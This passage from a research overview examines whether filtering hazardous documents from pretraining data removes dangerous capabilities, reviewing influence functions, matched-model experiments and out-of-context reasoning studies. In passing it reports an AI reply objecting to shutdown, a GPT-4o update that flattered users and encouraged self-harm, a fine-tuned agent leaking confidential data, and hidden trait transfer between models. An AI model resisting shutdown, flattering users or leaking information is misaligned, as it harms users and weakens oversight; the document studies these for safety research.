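The neighbours are less clearly a combination hazard. A protein that shares a third of its amino acids with a viral protein is more like a loose paraphrase than one step of a recipe. Some of the neighbours may even be viral in origin, since animal and bacterial genomes carry remnants of old infections, which are classified under the host. If so, part of the margin only corrected labelling errors.

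In another experiment, closer to the worry about permitted data, the team gave the largest tier 0 model extra training only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. Its rank correlation on held-out viral datasets rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model before that model had any such training. On a separate set of 16 viral datasets, the same training closed only 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model gained more from the same data and stayed ahead. Still, adding permitted measurements to permitted sequences restored part of the performance on viral proteins that a wide topic exclusion had removed.

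### Broad targets and narrow ones

Three recent reviews report that filtering works better on broad targets. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that it seems more effective on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing data on entire science or engineering domains can build more durable safeguards, but removing data on simple tendencies such as toxicity, or on niche scientific topics, does not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* makes a similar distinction between complex domains and simple tendencies, and adds that this difference makes it hard to choose safeguards in advance based on how well they are expected to work.

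These conclusions are not independent. The last two both base the broad side partly on O'Brien and colleagues' text models. For the narrow side, the first two both cite *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), which studied how much skill Evo 2 gained from training on the kind of sequences its developers had left out. The developers had excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are a small part of biology but a very large part of virology. This is nearly the same boundary as tier 2 in the protein study. The same exclusion could count as broad or narrow, depending on the comparison.

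Breadth also did not make the protein filter's effect last. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance at every model size, for less than $80 of computing even on the largest model.

Casper and colleagues also warn that results depend on how developers build the filter. One implementation had little effect on gpt-oss, an openly released model from OpenAI, and developers often don't publish how much data they removed. A weak result may therefore come from a narrow target, a poor filter, or both.

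Assuming the pattern is real, it would support the topic view if broad filters work by removing harmless documents that would jointly have supplied the capability. But broad filters may instead work because they miss fewer dangerous pages. To remove only the dangerous pages in a subject, a classifier has to tell them apart from harmless pages that use nearly the same words, and it will often fail. A filter that removes the whole subject also removes the pages the classifier would miss. If that is why broad filters work, a better document label would work as well as a topic exclusion, and the combination of harmless documents would not explain the pattern.

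Simple tendencies such as rudeness probably need another explanation. Rude text occurs in every subject, so removing any one subject would leave rude text in the others, and a model may need very little of it to learn how rudeness works.

The protein study helps to separate the effect of combining documents from the effect of missing some, because its labels came from a taxonomy and so contained few misses. Removing neighbouring sequences still added error, and more so in larger models, but most of the added error came from removing the target sequences. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many sequences (tier 0 instead of tier 3) increased the average added error on viral proteins only from 0.102 to 0.161. If text behaves similarly, most of the benefit of a broad filter comes from catching the directly hazardous documents. Removing their neighbours gives a smaller benefit and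 discards much more data, though it would be more worthwhile for larger models. It is uncertain whether text does behave similarly, because a document can explain a procedure that appears nowhere else, while a protein sequence contains no explanations, and no one has taxonomy labels for the web. A comparable test on text would need a corpus in which the experimenter knew every hazardous page, for example one about an invented subject.

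### The legitimate science inside the boundary

The main objection to excluding a topic is that most people who want to know about it have good reasons. Bengio and colleagues note that removing harmful examples may also reduce beneficial capabilities. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit capabilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

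The protein study's filtered models kept their performance on other proteins, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the retain domain was everything non-viral. Worse predictions about viral proteins counted as success for the filter, even though a vaccine researcher needs those predictions to be good. About 70% of the sequences that tier 1 removed came from outside the families known to infect eukaryotes. Many of these were from phages, which infect bacteria and are of little use for planning a human epidemic.

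Other text can make up for some of the lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents that their filter removed with extra general biology, and one of the team has since said that this made up for most of the lost harmless knowledge. This method helps students and biologists in nearby fields, but not specialists in the excluded subject. It also conflicts with a margin, because the best replacement text is on the closely related subjects that a margin removes. A developer who thinks the model can work out the excluded topic from those subjects shouldn't add more text about them.

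The developer can also train separate models for different users. After pretraining on the filtered corpus, one copy becomes the public model, while another trains further on the removed documents and goes only to people who have registered and shown that they need it. Maiwald and colleagues describe a related technique that gets both models from a single training run. It steers knowledge of the dangerous subject into a small part of the weights, which the developer deletes before public release. For biological data, the trusted research environments that Bloomfield and colleagues propose serve a similar purpose.

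Separate models restore some of what the compilation clause gives officials, but someone has to decide who gets access. Bloomfield and colleagues point to the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to consider requests for human genetic data, and where scientists have found refusals arbitrary and can rarely appeal them. The researchers want guaranteed deadlines, appeals to a neutral body, and an end to restrictions on data about a pathogen during a major outbreak.

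Another drawback of the fuller model is that, to train it, the developer must keep all the removed documents, sorted by subject and ready for use. That collection would be a good target for a thief. Maiwald and colleagues chose not to release theirs, even though every sequence in it came from a public database.

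## Judging the trained model instead of its data

Document labels, topic exclusions and coverage caps are all forecasts of what a model will learn from a corpus. A developer can also train the model and test it. People who prefer this approach treat hazard as a property of the trained model, which no label on the data can settle, whether the label covers a page, a set of facts or a whole subject. If A stands for everything about the training apart from the corpus, such as the size of the model and the amount of computing, then:

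H(C, A) = the harm that a model trained on C in manner A could help someone do

The other rules leave out A, even though the relatives of viral proteins that Maiwald and colleagues removed mattered far more to their largest models than to their smallest, so no single label on those sequences could have suited both. A label could refer to a reader of stated ability, like Quist's expert, but someone would still have to find out what a model of that ability learns from the corpus, and the reliable way to do that is to train one.

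Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether and when models can learn dangerous capabilities from innocuous data, how much data that takes and of what quality, and how the answers change with scale. They also ask whether filtering out one subject could have substantial unintended effects on a model's abilities in another. No theory can yet usefully predict which capabilities will emerge in a state-of-the-art model. Casper and colleagues suggest studying simple settings, but think the most relevant evidence would come from realistic changes to the training data of frontier models.

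### What an influence score measures

Data attribution is the attempt to work out how much each training example contributed to something a model does. The exact method is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the two models. This is impractical for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with a statistical tool called an influence function. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

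An influence score estimates how much more likely a model would be to produce a particular output if its corpus had contained one more copy of a particular document:

influence(d) = −∇f · G⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

Here f is the logarithm of the output's probability, and ∇f is the direction to move the weights to raise it fastest. ∇L(d) is the direction that most increases the model's error on document d, so the minus sign gives the direction in which training on d pushes the weights. G describes how sharply the error on the whole corpus rises as the weights move, so G⁻¹ shrinks the push most in directions where that error rises fastest. A document scores highly if training on it pushes the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely. On the scale that Grosse and colleagues use, a score of 1 means the output becomes about 2.7 times as likely, and a score of 0.1 means it becomes about a tenth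 more likely.

Grosse and colleagues plotted influence scores for eight outputs. On the 52-billion-parameter model, no training sequence scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The outputs contained far more information than a score of 1 could account for, so they concluded that the model had learned to produce them from many examples collectively. Still, on a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output.

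Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same tool to compare recall with reasoning in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. Relative to the information in the answer, single documents usually had much less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones. For the larger model, a document containing the answer was among the 500 most influential for 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones.

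The documents that ranked highly for the mathematical questions often demonstrated the method. For the larger model, documents with the slope formula or a program for it appeared in the top 100 for all 20 questions about the slope of a line. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. If dangerous problem-solving works like this, deleting every page that states a dangerous answer would leave the method in place. The pages that teach a method can also look harmless, as a page about slopes does under any hazard criterion.

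The evidence for that is limited. The questions covered school arithmetic and algebra, and the 5 million documents were only a sample of the corpus, because ranking the whole corpus for one question takes about as much compute as pretraining. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead rely on rare documents that the sample missed, although they think this is less likely. Influence was also not spread more evenly for reasoning. On the 35-billion-parameter model, the top documents held a slightly larger share of the total influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones.

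Influence scores also estimate only the effects of small changes to a finished model. Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss abrupt or nonlinear developments during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. Learning to combine scattered facts may be one such development.

### Why single scores don't add up

A developer worried about combination hazards needs the effect of a group of documents, and the usual shortcut is to add up the members' scores. Two simple cases show how this goes wrong. Suppose a model either has a capability (1) or lacks it (0):

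| Pages in the corpus | Each page supplies half | Both pages supply the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only one of them | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

If each page supplies half of the information, as with the newspaper and the trade gazette that identify the swimming-pool donor, removing either page from the full corpus makes the model lose the capability. Each page scores 1, so the sum is 2, but removing both has an effect of only 1. If both pages give the same oven temperature, removing either one changes nothing, so the sum is 0, but removing both again has an effect of 1. A document that scores 0 can therefore belong to a group whose removal has a large effect.

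Summed influence scores often do better than this on real data. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the scores correlated well with the results of retraining across many kinds of groups, even when the predicted effect sizes were far off. Their analysis showed that the correlation depends on particular conditions and need not hold in general.

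*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that the average effect of deleting a group, over randomly drawn training sets, equals the sum of the individual influences plus a residual term. This average can almost completely hide a combination hazard. The real corpus contains all nine plum cake pages, but if each page has an even chance of being in a randomly drawn training set, all nine appear together in only one set out of 512, and the other 511 don't reveal the hazard.

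Newer methods add a correction for pairs. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, estimate how much a model's error rises when a group S is removed:

effect(S) ≈ sum of single(d) for d in S + ½ × sum of pair(a, b) for all a and b in S

Here single(d) is the estimated rise from removing d alone. The pair term is positive when two examples push the model in similar directions, so the estimated rise from removing both is greater than the sum of their single scores, and negative when they push in opposite directions. To check the estimate, Heo and colleagues retrained small models without chosen groups of similar examples. The estimate ranked the groups more accurately than the plain sum did in all six settings, but the largest model was a modestly sized image classifier.

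Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, ran a comparable check on text. They predicted how well a 50-million-parameter language model would do on question sets after training on various subsets of a corpus, then trained it on each subset. The best additive method's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.174 with the real results. Their own method, which also accounts for overlap between documents, reached 0.361, still far from the 1 of a perfect ranking. Both corrections work with pairs of documents, so they could only roughly represent a procedure that is useless until all nine steps are present.

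### Training matched models

A more direct test is to train models that differ only in the documents under suspicion. With an invented recipe in place of a dangerous capability, it would go as follows:

1. The experimenter writes tasks that a model can complete only if it has all nine steps of the recipe.
2. A search finds every document that states the whole recipe or the answer to a task, and the experimenter deletes these from the corpus altogether, so that no model can simply copy.
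3. The experimenter collects a set S of documents that each passed the filter and that jointly supply the nine steps.
4. One corpus keeps S. In the other, unrelated text of similar length and quality replaces it, so that both models train on the same amount.
5. The experimenter trains the same model design from scratch on each corpus, several times with different random starting weights, since two runs on identical data also differ.
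6. All the models then attempt the tasks, along with questions about single steps and about unrelated subjects.

If the models that saw S do better on the whole tasks, by more than the variation between repeated runs, S contributed to the capability. The questions about single steps help interpret a failure, because if a model never learned the steps, its failure is weak evidence about whether models combine them.

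A positive result does not yet prove that the documents acted in combination. One page in S may have given away most of the recipe and slipped past the filter. To check, the experimenter can split S into halves S₁ and S₂ and train on two more corpora, each containing one half. If f is the score on the whole tasks, then:

interaction = f(S₁ and S₂) − f(S₁ only) − f(S₂ only) + f(neither)

Suppose the models score 60% with both halves, 12% with only S₁, 13% with only the other half, and 10% with neither. The interaction is 45 percentage points, so nearly all of the gain depends on having both halves. If the model with only S₁ scored 58% and the model with only the other half scored 12%, the interaction would be 0, and the experimenter should look for a mislabelled page in S₁.

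The tier 1 and tier 0 models in the protein study were a matched pair of this kind. No such experiment has yet tested Casper and colleagues' question on text from a realistic corpus.

### What it costs, and why small models mislead

Testing a single suspected combination with four corpora and three starting points for each takes twelve training runs. Developers of the largest models cannot spare twelve runs that each last weeks or months. Min and colleagues chose a 50-million-parameter model because they had to retrain it for every subset they tested.

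Rathi and Radford show how to do matched training at a manageable size. They trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text, using eight high-end chips for the larger ones. They used medicine as the forget domain because they could not afford to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous capabilities. Below 1.8 billion parameters, even the unfiltered models did too badly on exam questions to show whether filtering had worked. The 1.8-billion-parameter models also performed poorly when trained on ordinary web text, so they needed an education-focused corpus.

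For the smaller models, Rathi and Radford measured how well each one predicted medical text. That works for a filter meant to remove a whole subject, but it is a poor measure for a hazard that comes from combining pages, because a model could predict each of the nine cake pages well and still be unable to put them together.

Small models also seem to make different connections from large ones. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training sequences that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little to do with its meaning. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared little wording with the conversation but had related themes, such as a man struggling to survive in a desert. A larger model might therefore connect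 the flour merchant's page with the apprentice's interview even if a small model trained on the same pages never does.

A negative result from a small model is weak evidence that a larger model would be safe, but a positive result is stronger evidence that it would be unsafe. Training models of several sizes can show whether the gap widens with size, though a trend across small models may not hold for a capability that appears suddenly.

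Another way to save money is to train one model partway, copy it, and continue training one copy with S and the other without. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, suggest this kind of branching to test how the value of data changes during training. But they note that the same data can have a different effect at another stage of training, so a test that adds S only near the end may not match a run with S mixed in throughout.

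### Late answers and missing questions

The most practical objection is that the developer tests the model after paying to train it. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may discover poor data curation only at the end of a long run and might have to retrain from scratch. A developer can catch some problems earlier by testing the model at intervals during training, although some capabilities may appear only late. If the model is still private, the developer loses time and money but has not yet put anyone at risk.

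Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer recall it if a test reveals a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version after outsiders found the problem. It could not have done this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Open models must therefore be tested before release, including after changes that users might make, such as further training on harmful material. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of that kind before release. They also suggest staged release, in which a developer gives a small group access before publishing the weights.

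Tests can also miss a capability that a model has. Casper and colleagues point out that results depend on how testers draw out a capability, and a little extra training or longer reasoning can take a model well beyond its advertised abilities. The matched comparison has the same weakness, since poor prompts could make both models fail and hide a difference between them.

Testing the trained model has a clear advantage over listing dangerous combinations. The tester has to name only the outcome, and the model may reach it by a route that no expert listed. But an outcome that nobody thought to name still goes untested, whereas excluding a topic from the training data may prevent it anyway.

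If testing shows that the model has the dangerous capability, the developer must still decide which documents to drop from the next corpus, and influence scores are an unreliable guide. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment on toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. A finer method that suppressed about 2% of individual tokens reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Toxicity is a simple tendency, so these figures may not carry over to a technical capability, but they show that ranking documents individually can be a poor way to choose what to delete.

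The developer could instead retrain with different halves of the suspect documents missing. That works if every document is necessary. If each half contains its own copy of every step, the model keeps the capability whichever half is removed, and the developer might wrongly clear all of the documents.

Training methods may make the choice of data less critical. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), methods that steer knowledge of a subject into a removable part of the weights can partly limit the effect of harmful examples that a labeller mistook for benign ones. The developer must still label enough of the subject to show the model what belongs in that part. A mislabelled page about the subject resembles the labelled ones, so there is more reason to expect its contents to end up there than an oven temperature mentioned in a complaint about an electricity bill.

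## Do models assemble what no training document states?

Whether a developer needs to assess groups of documents, and not just each document separately, depends on what a model does with the documents that a filter keeps. If models only repeat what some page already contains, correct labels on the pages are enough, and topic exclusions and coverage caps discard useful text without reducing the hazard. But the labels miss part of the hazard if models can combine harmless pages into something harmful that none of them contains. Nobody in this dispute doubts that people can combine pages this way, given time.

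### What people have pieced together from print

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how hard it would be for one more country to design a bomb. It hired young physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons. They could use only unclassified information, with basic computing and technical support. Three people took part, one of them as a replacement. The work ended in April 1967, after about three person-years over two and a half years. The public summary is heavily redacted, but the laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible.

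This is weaker support for the mosaic theory than it might seem, because the physicists also did their own calculations. Part of the result therefore came from their training in physics, and Quist would have called them expert compilers. The experiment does give a rough estimate of the effort involved. The Manhattan Project guideline that Quist cites set its threshold at 15 person-years of saved effort, and a document that saved an adversary this entire project would have fallen far short of that.

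In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published a medical hypothesis that he had found by comparing two groups of papers that did not cite each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The other reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off blood flow to the fingers, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help these patients, a connection nobody had made before.

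If one literature connected A to B and another connected B to C, he could propose a link from A to C. He later built software called Arrowsmith, which looks for terms shared by two sets of articles and leaves a person to judge which of them matter. The inference takes one step once a reader has both papers. The hard part is knowing which two literatures to compare out of all of medicine. The result was also only a hypothesis, which doctors still had to test on patients.

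### A city that no document names

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) brought the question to language models. It was motivated by the concern that, even if a developer deleted every statement of a dangerous fact, a model might still infer the fact from hints scattered across the remaining documents. The team studied this with fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples. The researchers invented hidden values, wrote thousands of examples that each gave a small clue, and then asked the model for the value with no examples in the prompt.

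In one task, each example gave the distance or compass direction between a known city and a place called only "City 50337", which was Paris. The known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the team added a random error of up to 200 km to the distances. There were five such hidden cities, with about 5,000 examples for each. After the fine-tuning, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, gave the right city 56% of the time when asked for its name. It could also use what it had inferred, putting 57% of its probability on the local food when offered five foods, four of them from neighbouring countries.

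The other four tasks hid different kinds of value:

| Task | What one example contained | What was hidden | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with the examples in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | a distance or direction to a known city | which city it was | right name 56% of the time | no better than the baseline |
| Coins | the result of one flip | the coin's chance of heads | leaned the right way, low accuracy | essentially failed |
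| Functions | one input and output of a function with a random name | the function's rule | wrote most of the simple rules | above the baseline, worse than fine-tuning |
| Mixture of functions | three inputs and outputs, with no function name | which two of five functions were in use | poor, but above the baseline | above the baseline, worse than fine-tuning |
| Parity | whether the sum of several variables, each 0 or 1, was odd | the value of each variable | 80% probability on the right value, on average | essentially failed |

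The baseline was usually how often the model gave the same answer to questions about a different hidden value, which measures how much of its success came from a habit of saying "Paris". The last column shows results for a model without fine-tuning, which had up to 200 training examples in its prompt and was not allowed to reason in writing. Its failures suggest that the fine-tuned models did not simply recall a few examples and work out the answer when asked, but probably formed it during training. The comparison isn't quite fair, since fine-tuning used thousands of examples, but going from 10 examples in the prompt to 200 hardly helped.

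GPT-4, the stronger model, did better on average than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks both models took. The team didn't run GPT-4 on the functions task because fine-tuning it was expensive. On coins, mixtures and parity, GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at the training task, so its advantage came from drawing conclusions from what it had learned.

GPT-3.5 could often write the rule for a function that subtracted 1, but showed no sign of having learned the rule for one that added 5. It usually answered that the second function added a small number, but gave the wrong number. The model was trained to combine eight of the 19 functions. On the other 11, it beat its baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one function to the output of another. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned models tended to answer Istanbul, even when the examples included distances to other Turkish towns, so the team used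 only large, famous cities.

That last failure matters for filtering. In every task, the hidden value was something the model already knew well, such as a famous city or a simple sum. A filter that works removes the dangerous information itself from the corpus, so the model would have to use the remaining clues to infer something it had never seen. If the pull towards Istanbul is typical, the model will often settle on a familiar answer near the right one.

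Two of the tasks also show how much quantity hazards can differ. A handful of distances, even with errors of 200 km, narrows a place down to one region, and the examples covered 500 known cities. To hide the city, a developer would have to delete nearly all of the examples. Coin flips are much noisier evidence. *Connecting the Dots* calculates that telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips, however clever the reader is. If the coin's bias is the secret, a corpus with fewer flips protects it against any future model, provided there is no other evidence about the coin. Most labels don't hold for every future model, because they depend on how able the reader is.

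The scores come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The team thought models were unlikely to make such inferences in contexts that matter for safety, which would take much more complex reasoning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) has since repeated the hidden-function and hidden-city tests on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its pretraining. The ability to name the hidden function or city came and went from one checkpoint to the next. The paper's tentative explanation is that the internal representations the inference relies on can suddenly break and recover as pretraining continues. A developer who sees a model fail such a test at one checkpoint has therefore learned little about how the next checkpoint will do.

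### Two facts from two documents

Swanson's step from A through B to C has a close counterpart in two-hop questions. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented people and towns so that no model could have seen the answers before. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a town called Showing. The question is where Russ's spouse was born.

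The researchers wrote 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included both the separate facts and the two-hop answer, with and without the reasoning written out, to give the models practice in joining facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. The researchers fine-tuned four models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, and asked them the two-hop questions about those 243 chains.

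The models answered well when they wrote out the intermediate step ("Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in..."), but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they could recall each separate fact almost perfectly.

Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this. A language model processes text through a fixed sequence of layers, so it can use the first fact to look up the second only if the first is stored in an earlier layer. If facts were spread across layers at random and order were the only obstacle, accuracy would be near 50%, because the order would be right about half the time. The researchers forced the facts into the right layers, but the models still failed. An extra training signal that pushed the model to represent "Hay" internally at the right moment didn't help either. They guess that training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce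 the name Hay as an answer, but doesn't make the name usable inside the model as the start of another lookup. The problem goes away if the model writes the name down, because it then reads the name as input.

Models could combine two facts without writing out the reasoning when both facts were in the same document or in the prompt, or when one of them was a real fact. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that an invented woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and was then asked for the creator or release year of her favourite language. It got about 20% right without writing out its reasoning. It could recall the real facts only about 65% of the time, so it combined the facts in very roughly a third of the cases where it could have.

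The result about shared documents is mildly encouraging for filtering, because the pairs of new facts that a model joins silently are mostly pairs that already appear on one page, where a document classifier gets both as input. The result about written reasoning is more discouraging, and it matters more. Balesni and colleagues were interested in silent reasoning because they wanted to know whether overseers could monitor a model by reading what it writes, but a person who wants the recipe doesn't care whether the model wrote out its steps. A developer could watch for such reasoning only if it had kept the model's weights private.

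These tests are limited, though, because a question like "where was Russ's spouse born?" specifies which person to start from and which two facts to look up, whereas Swanson had to work out which facts to connect from among thousands of papers.

Chance also plays a large part. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) used two small public models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, each available in ten versions that differ only in the random seed, the arbitrary starting point for pretraining. It gave every version the same kind of fine-tuning on an invented world of people, cities and countries, then tested them on two-hop questions about people whose facts the training had never joined. The smaller versions got between 21% and 32% right, and the larger ones between 30% and 54%. A model guessing among the invented countries would also get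 some right, so the spread between versions is more informative than the scores themselves. Two developers using the same design and corpus could end up with models that differ by nearly a factor of two in this ability.

### A character from small details

A model can also pick up a manner or an identity from many small details. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to give bird names from the 19th century made it act in general as if it came from the 19th century. Old bird names are harmless, and none of the entries contains an instruction to act this way.

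The effect occurs in more than one model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes an automated pipeline for building such training sets. The pipeline built its sets for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers then fine-tuned five other models on each set. In 72% of cases the side effect appeared in all five. The figure was 85% for a 19th-century behaviour and 55% for one labelled "drunk driving".

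The same experiment included auditors, who tried to pick the side effect of a training set from a list of options. When they picked correctly, the effect carried over to all five models 84% of the time. When none of them did, it carried over to all five 53% of the time. So the effects that an inspection is most likely to miss carry over less often, but more than half of them still reached every model.

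*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested abduction, which is closer to recognition. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. The researchers then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of the habits, and asked the model its name.

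After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It did so 49% of the time without any replies, so the gain was about 35 points. It failed to identify the other two, and GPT-4o mini identified none. In a further experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages to use more words beginning with vowels. The version previously trained on text about Axolotl reached a 50% share of such words after four stages, while a version without that earlier training took seven. GPT-4o mini showed no such gain.

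We can learn little about dangerous knowledge from these results. A model that talks like a Victorian after training on old bird names already knew how Victorians talked, so the training changed which abilities it used without adding new ones. If a filter has kept dangerous knowledge out of a model, this kind of training has no existing knowledge to bring out.

### Why traits that survive filtering are a separate matter

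A July 2026 finding is easy to confuse with combination hazard. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic logs of an AI agent using software tools. Some steps in the logs were harmful, such as slowing down someone else's program. She then placed the model in a staged scenario where it could leak confidential information.

The original model leaked in 4.6% of runs, and the model trained on the harmful logs leaked in 24.9%. Dixit then had a language model remove every harmful step from the logs and trained on the rest. The leak rate was 24.6%, so the filter had essentially no effect. Training on logs that the same generator had written as harmless from the start produced a rate of 15.5%, and training on an unrelated public set of tool-use examples produced 7.3%. Dixit concludes that the bad disposition came from the way the logs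 were generated and was spread thinly through all of them.

She ran the key test on one model with one prompt, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere, but related work found similar effects. She cites a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues in which one model passed a trait to another through sequences of numbers when the two shared a base model. In 2026, Draganov and colleagues transferred traits between different model families, even after paraphrasing the whole dataset.

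This evidence concerns behavior rather than knowledge, since the original model already leaked now and then and the training made it more common. A recipe contains specific facts, and if nothing in the corpus gives or implies the soaking time of the plums, the model can only guess. The logs also came from one generator following one set of instructions, so they could share a style that a step-by-step filter doesn't detect, whereas the nine pages about the cake have nine unconnected authors.

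The two concerns could both arise when developers replace filtered-out documents with text written by another model, because the new text would bring in that model's habits. Dixit's result is a reason to check which model wrote the text, but it doesn't show that facts can be passed on the same way.

### How much of a nine-step recipe these tests cover

The hazard that worries developers most is a long practical procedure. The knowledge experiments stop well short of one:

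| What the model had to combine | Where it met the pieces | Reasoning in writing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| thousands of clues to one hidden value | fine-tuning | no | worked for simple, familiar values, unreliably |
| two invented facts in separate documents | fine-tuning | no | chance level |
| two invented facts in separate documents | fine-tuning | yes | good accuracy |
| an invented fact and a real one | fine-tuning and pretraining | no | about 20% correct |
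| descriptions of a chatbot and samples of its replies | fine-tuning and the prompt | no | one chatbot of three, larger model only |
| the steps of a long procedure | | | not attempted |

Every row with a result relies on fine-tuning for at least some of the pieces. The case that matters most for a filter, where all the pieces come from pretraining, is also the hardest to test cleanly. Models do answer some two-hop questions about the real world, but Balesni and colleagues point out that the corpus may already contain the answer, or that the two facts may appear on the same page. Pretraining corpora are too large to search well enough to rule out either possibility.

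Fine-tuning data also repeats information. Each hidden city had about 5,000 examples, and Balesni and colleagues phrased each question and answer in 30 different ways, whereas the complaint about the baker's electricity bill appears once. *Connecting the Dots* notes that ordinary pretraining text is full of irrelevant documents, which could make such inferences harder, but is also more varied than a special dataset, which could make them easier.

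Following a procedure also requires something different from what most of these tests measure. The nine steps of the plum cake are all stated outright, so the model needs very little inference but has to remember every step. If it recalls each step correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all nine right only about 39% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 91%. A fairly small improvement in memory can therefore look like the sudden arrival of an ability. The calculation is stricter than real cooking, since a cook who gets seven steps right may still make something edible.

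The model also has to connect the nine pages to one another, and the experiments made this easier than it would be in practice. In the two-hop tests, the question stated which relations to follow. In the city task, every relevant example carried the same label, "City 50337", which identified the examples to combine. Only the mixture task removed the label, and GPT-3.5 did poorly on it. The electricity complaint isn't labelled "step six", so a model asked for the recipe would have to connect the complaint with the apprentice's interview through the baker's name, or through what it has learned about cakes.

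A user can supply part of that link. Someone who already knows that a recipe needs flour, a soaking time and an oven temperature can ask for each in turn, and the model only has to recall them. Most of the danger from scattered steps may therefore come from users who know the outline but lack the details. In those cases, corpus coverage matters much more than the model's ability to infer. To answer one vague question with a complete procedure that no page contains, a model would need abilities that none of these experiments has shown.

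Original research by models is relevant because a new result is, by definition, stated in no training document. A model that produces one has certainly gone beyond repeating pages, and the caution in *Connecting the Dots* about what models could do in 2024 should carry little weight against that. But such results provide almost no evidence about whether models can assemble information from a filtered corpus. They usually come from long written reasoning, often with tools and with people choosing the problem, and nobody knows which documents the models drew on. The best cases also tend to be ones where an answer is easy to check. A model can try a thousand proofs and keep the one that a program accepts, but somebody has to bake a cake to find out whether its plums needed another hour in the tea.

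### An experiment that would settle it

Comparing matched models trained with and without the suspect documents is the right kind of test, and the findings above suggest what it should contain.

The test should use an invented craft, such as dyeing cloth with a plant that doesn't exist, so that the corpus can't already contain the full method. The corpus should still include material on ordinary dyeing, since real filters leave neighbouring subjects in place. Each step should appear in a different pretraining document, in the kind of source where such details are really found. The documents should share no label that marks them as parts of one method.

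The experimenter should then vary how often each step appears, from one mention to a thousand. Some corpora should leave out one step, to see whether the model fills the gap from its general knowledge of dyeing. Because the ten versions of the small models differ, the experimenter must repeat runs with different seeds, and should also test more than one checkpoint.

Finally, the questions should come in at least three forms. Some would ask for a single step, some would list the headings of all the steps and ask the model to fill them in, and others would ask only how to dye the cloth. The model should answer all of them both directly and with written reasoning.

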